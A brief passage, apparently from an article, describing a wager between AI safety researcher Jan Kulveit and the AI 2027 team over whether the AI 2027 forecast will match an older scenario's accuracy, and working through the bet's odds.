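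Kokotajlo told Collier that his record should make people trust *AI 2027* somewhat more, though not completely. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, has bet that *AI 2027* won't be as accurate as the older scenario when judges compare them in April 2028. The *AI 2027* team wins $800 if it is and pays $100 if it isn't, so the team should take the bet if it thinks its chance of winning is better than one in nine. The team member who announced the bet disagreed with Kokotajlo and thought that even these odds were "basically giving money away" to Kulveit.
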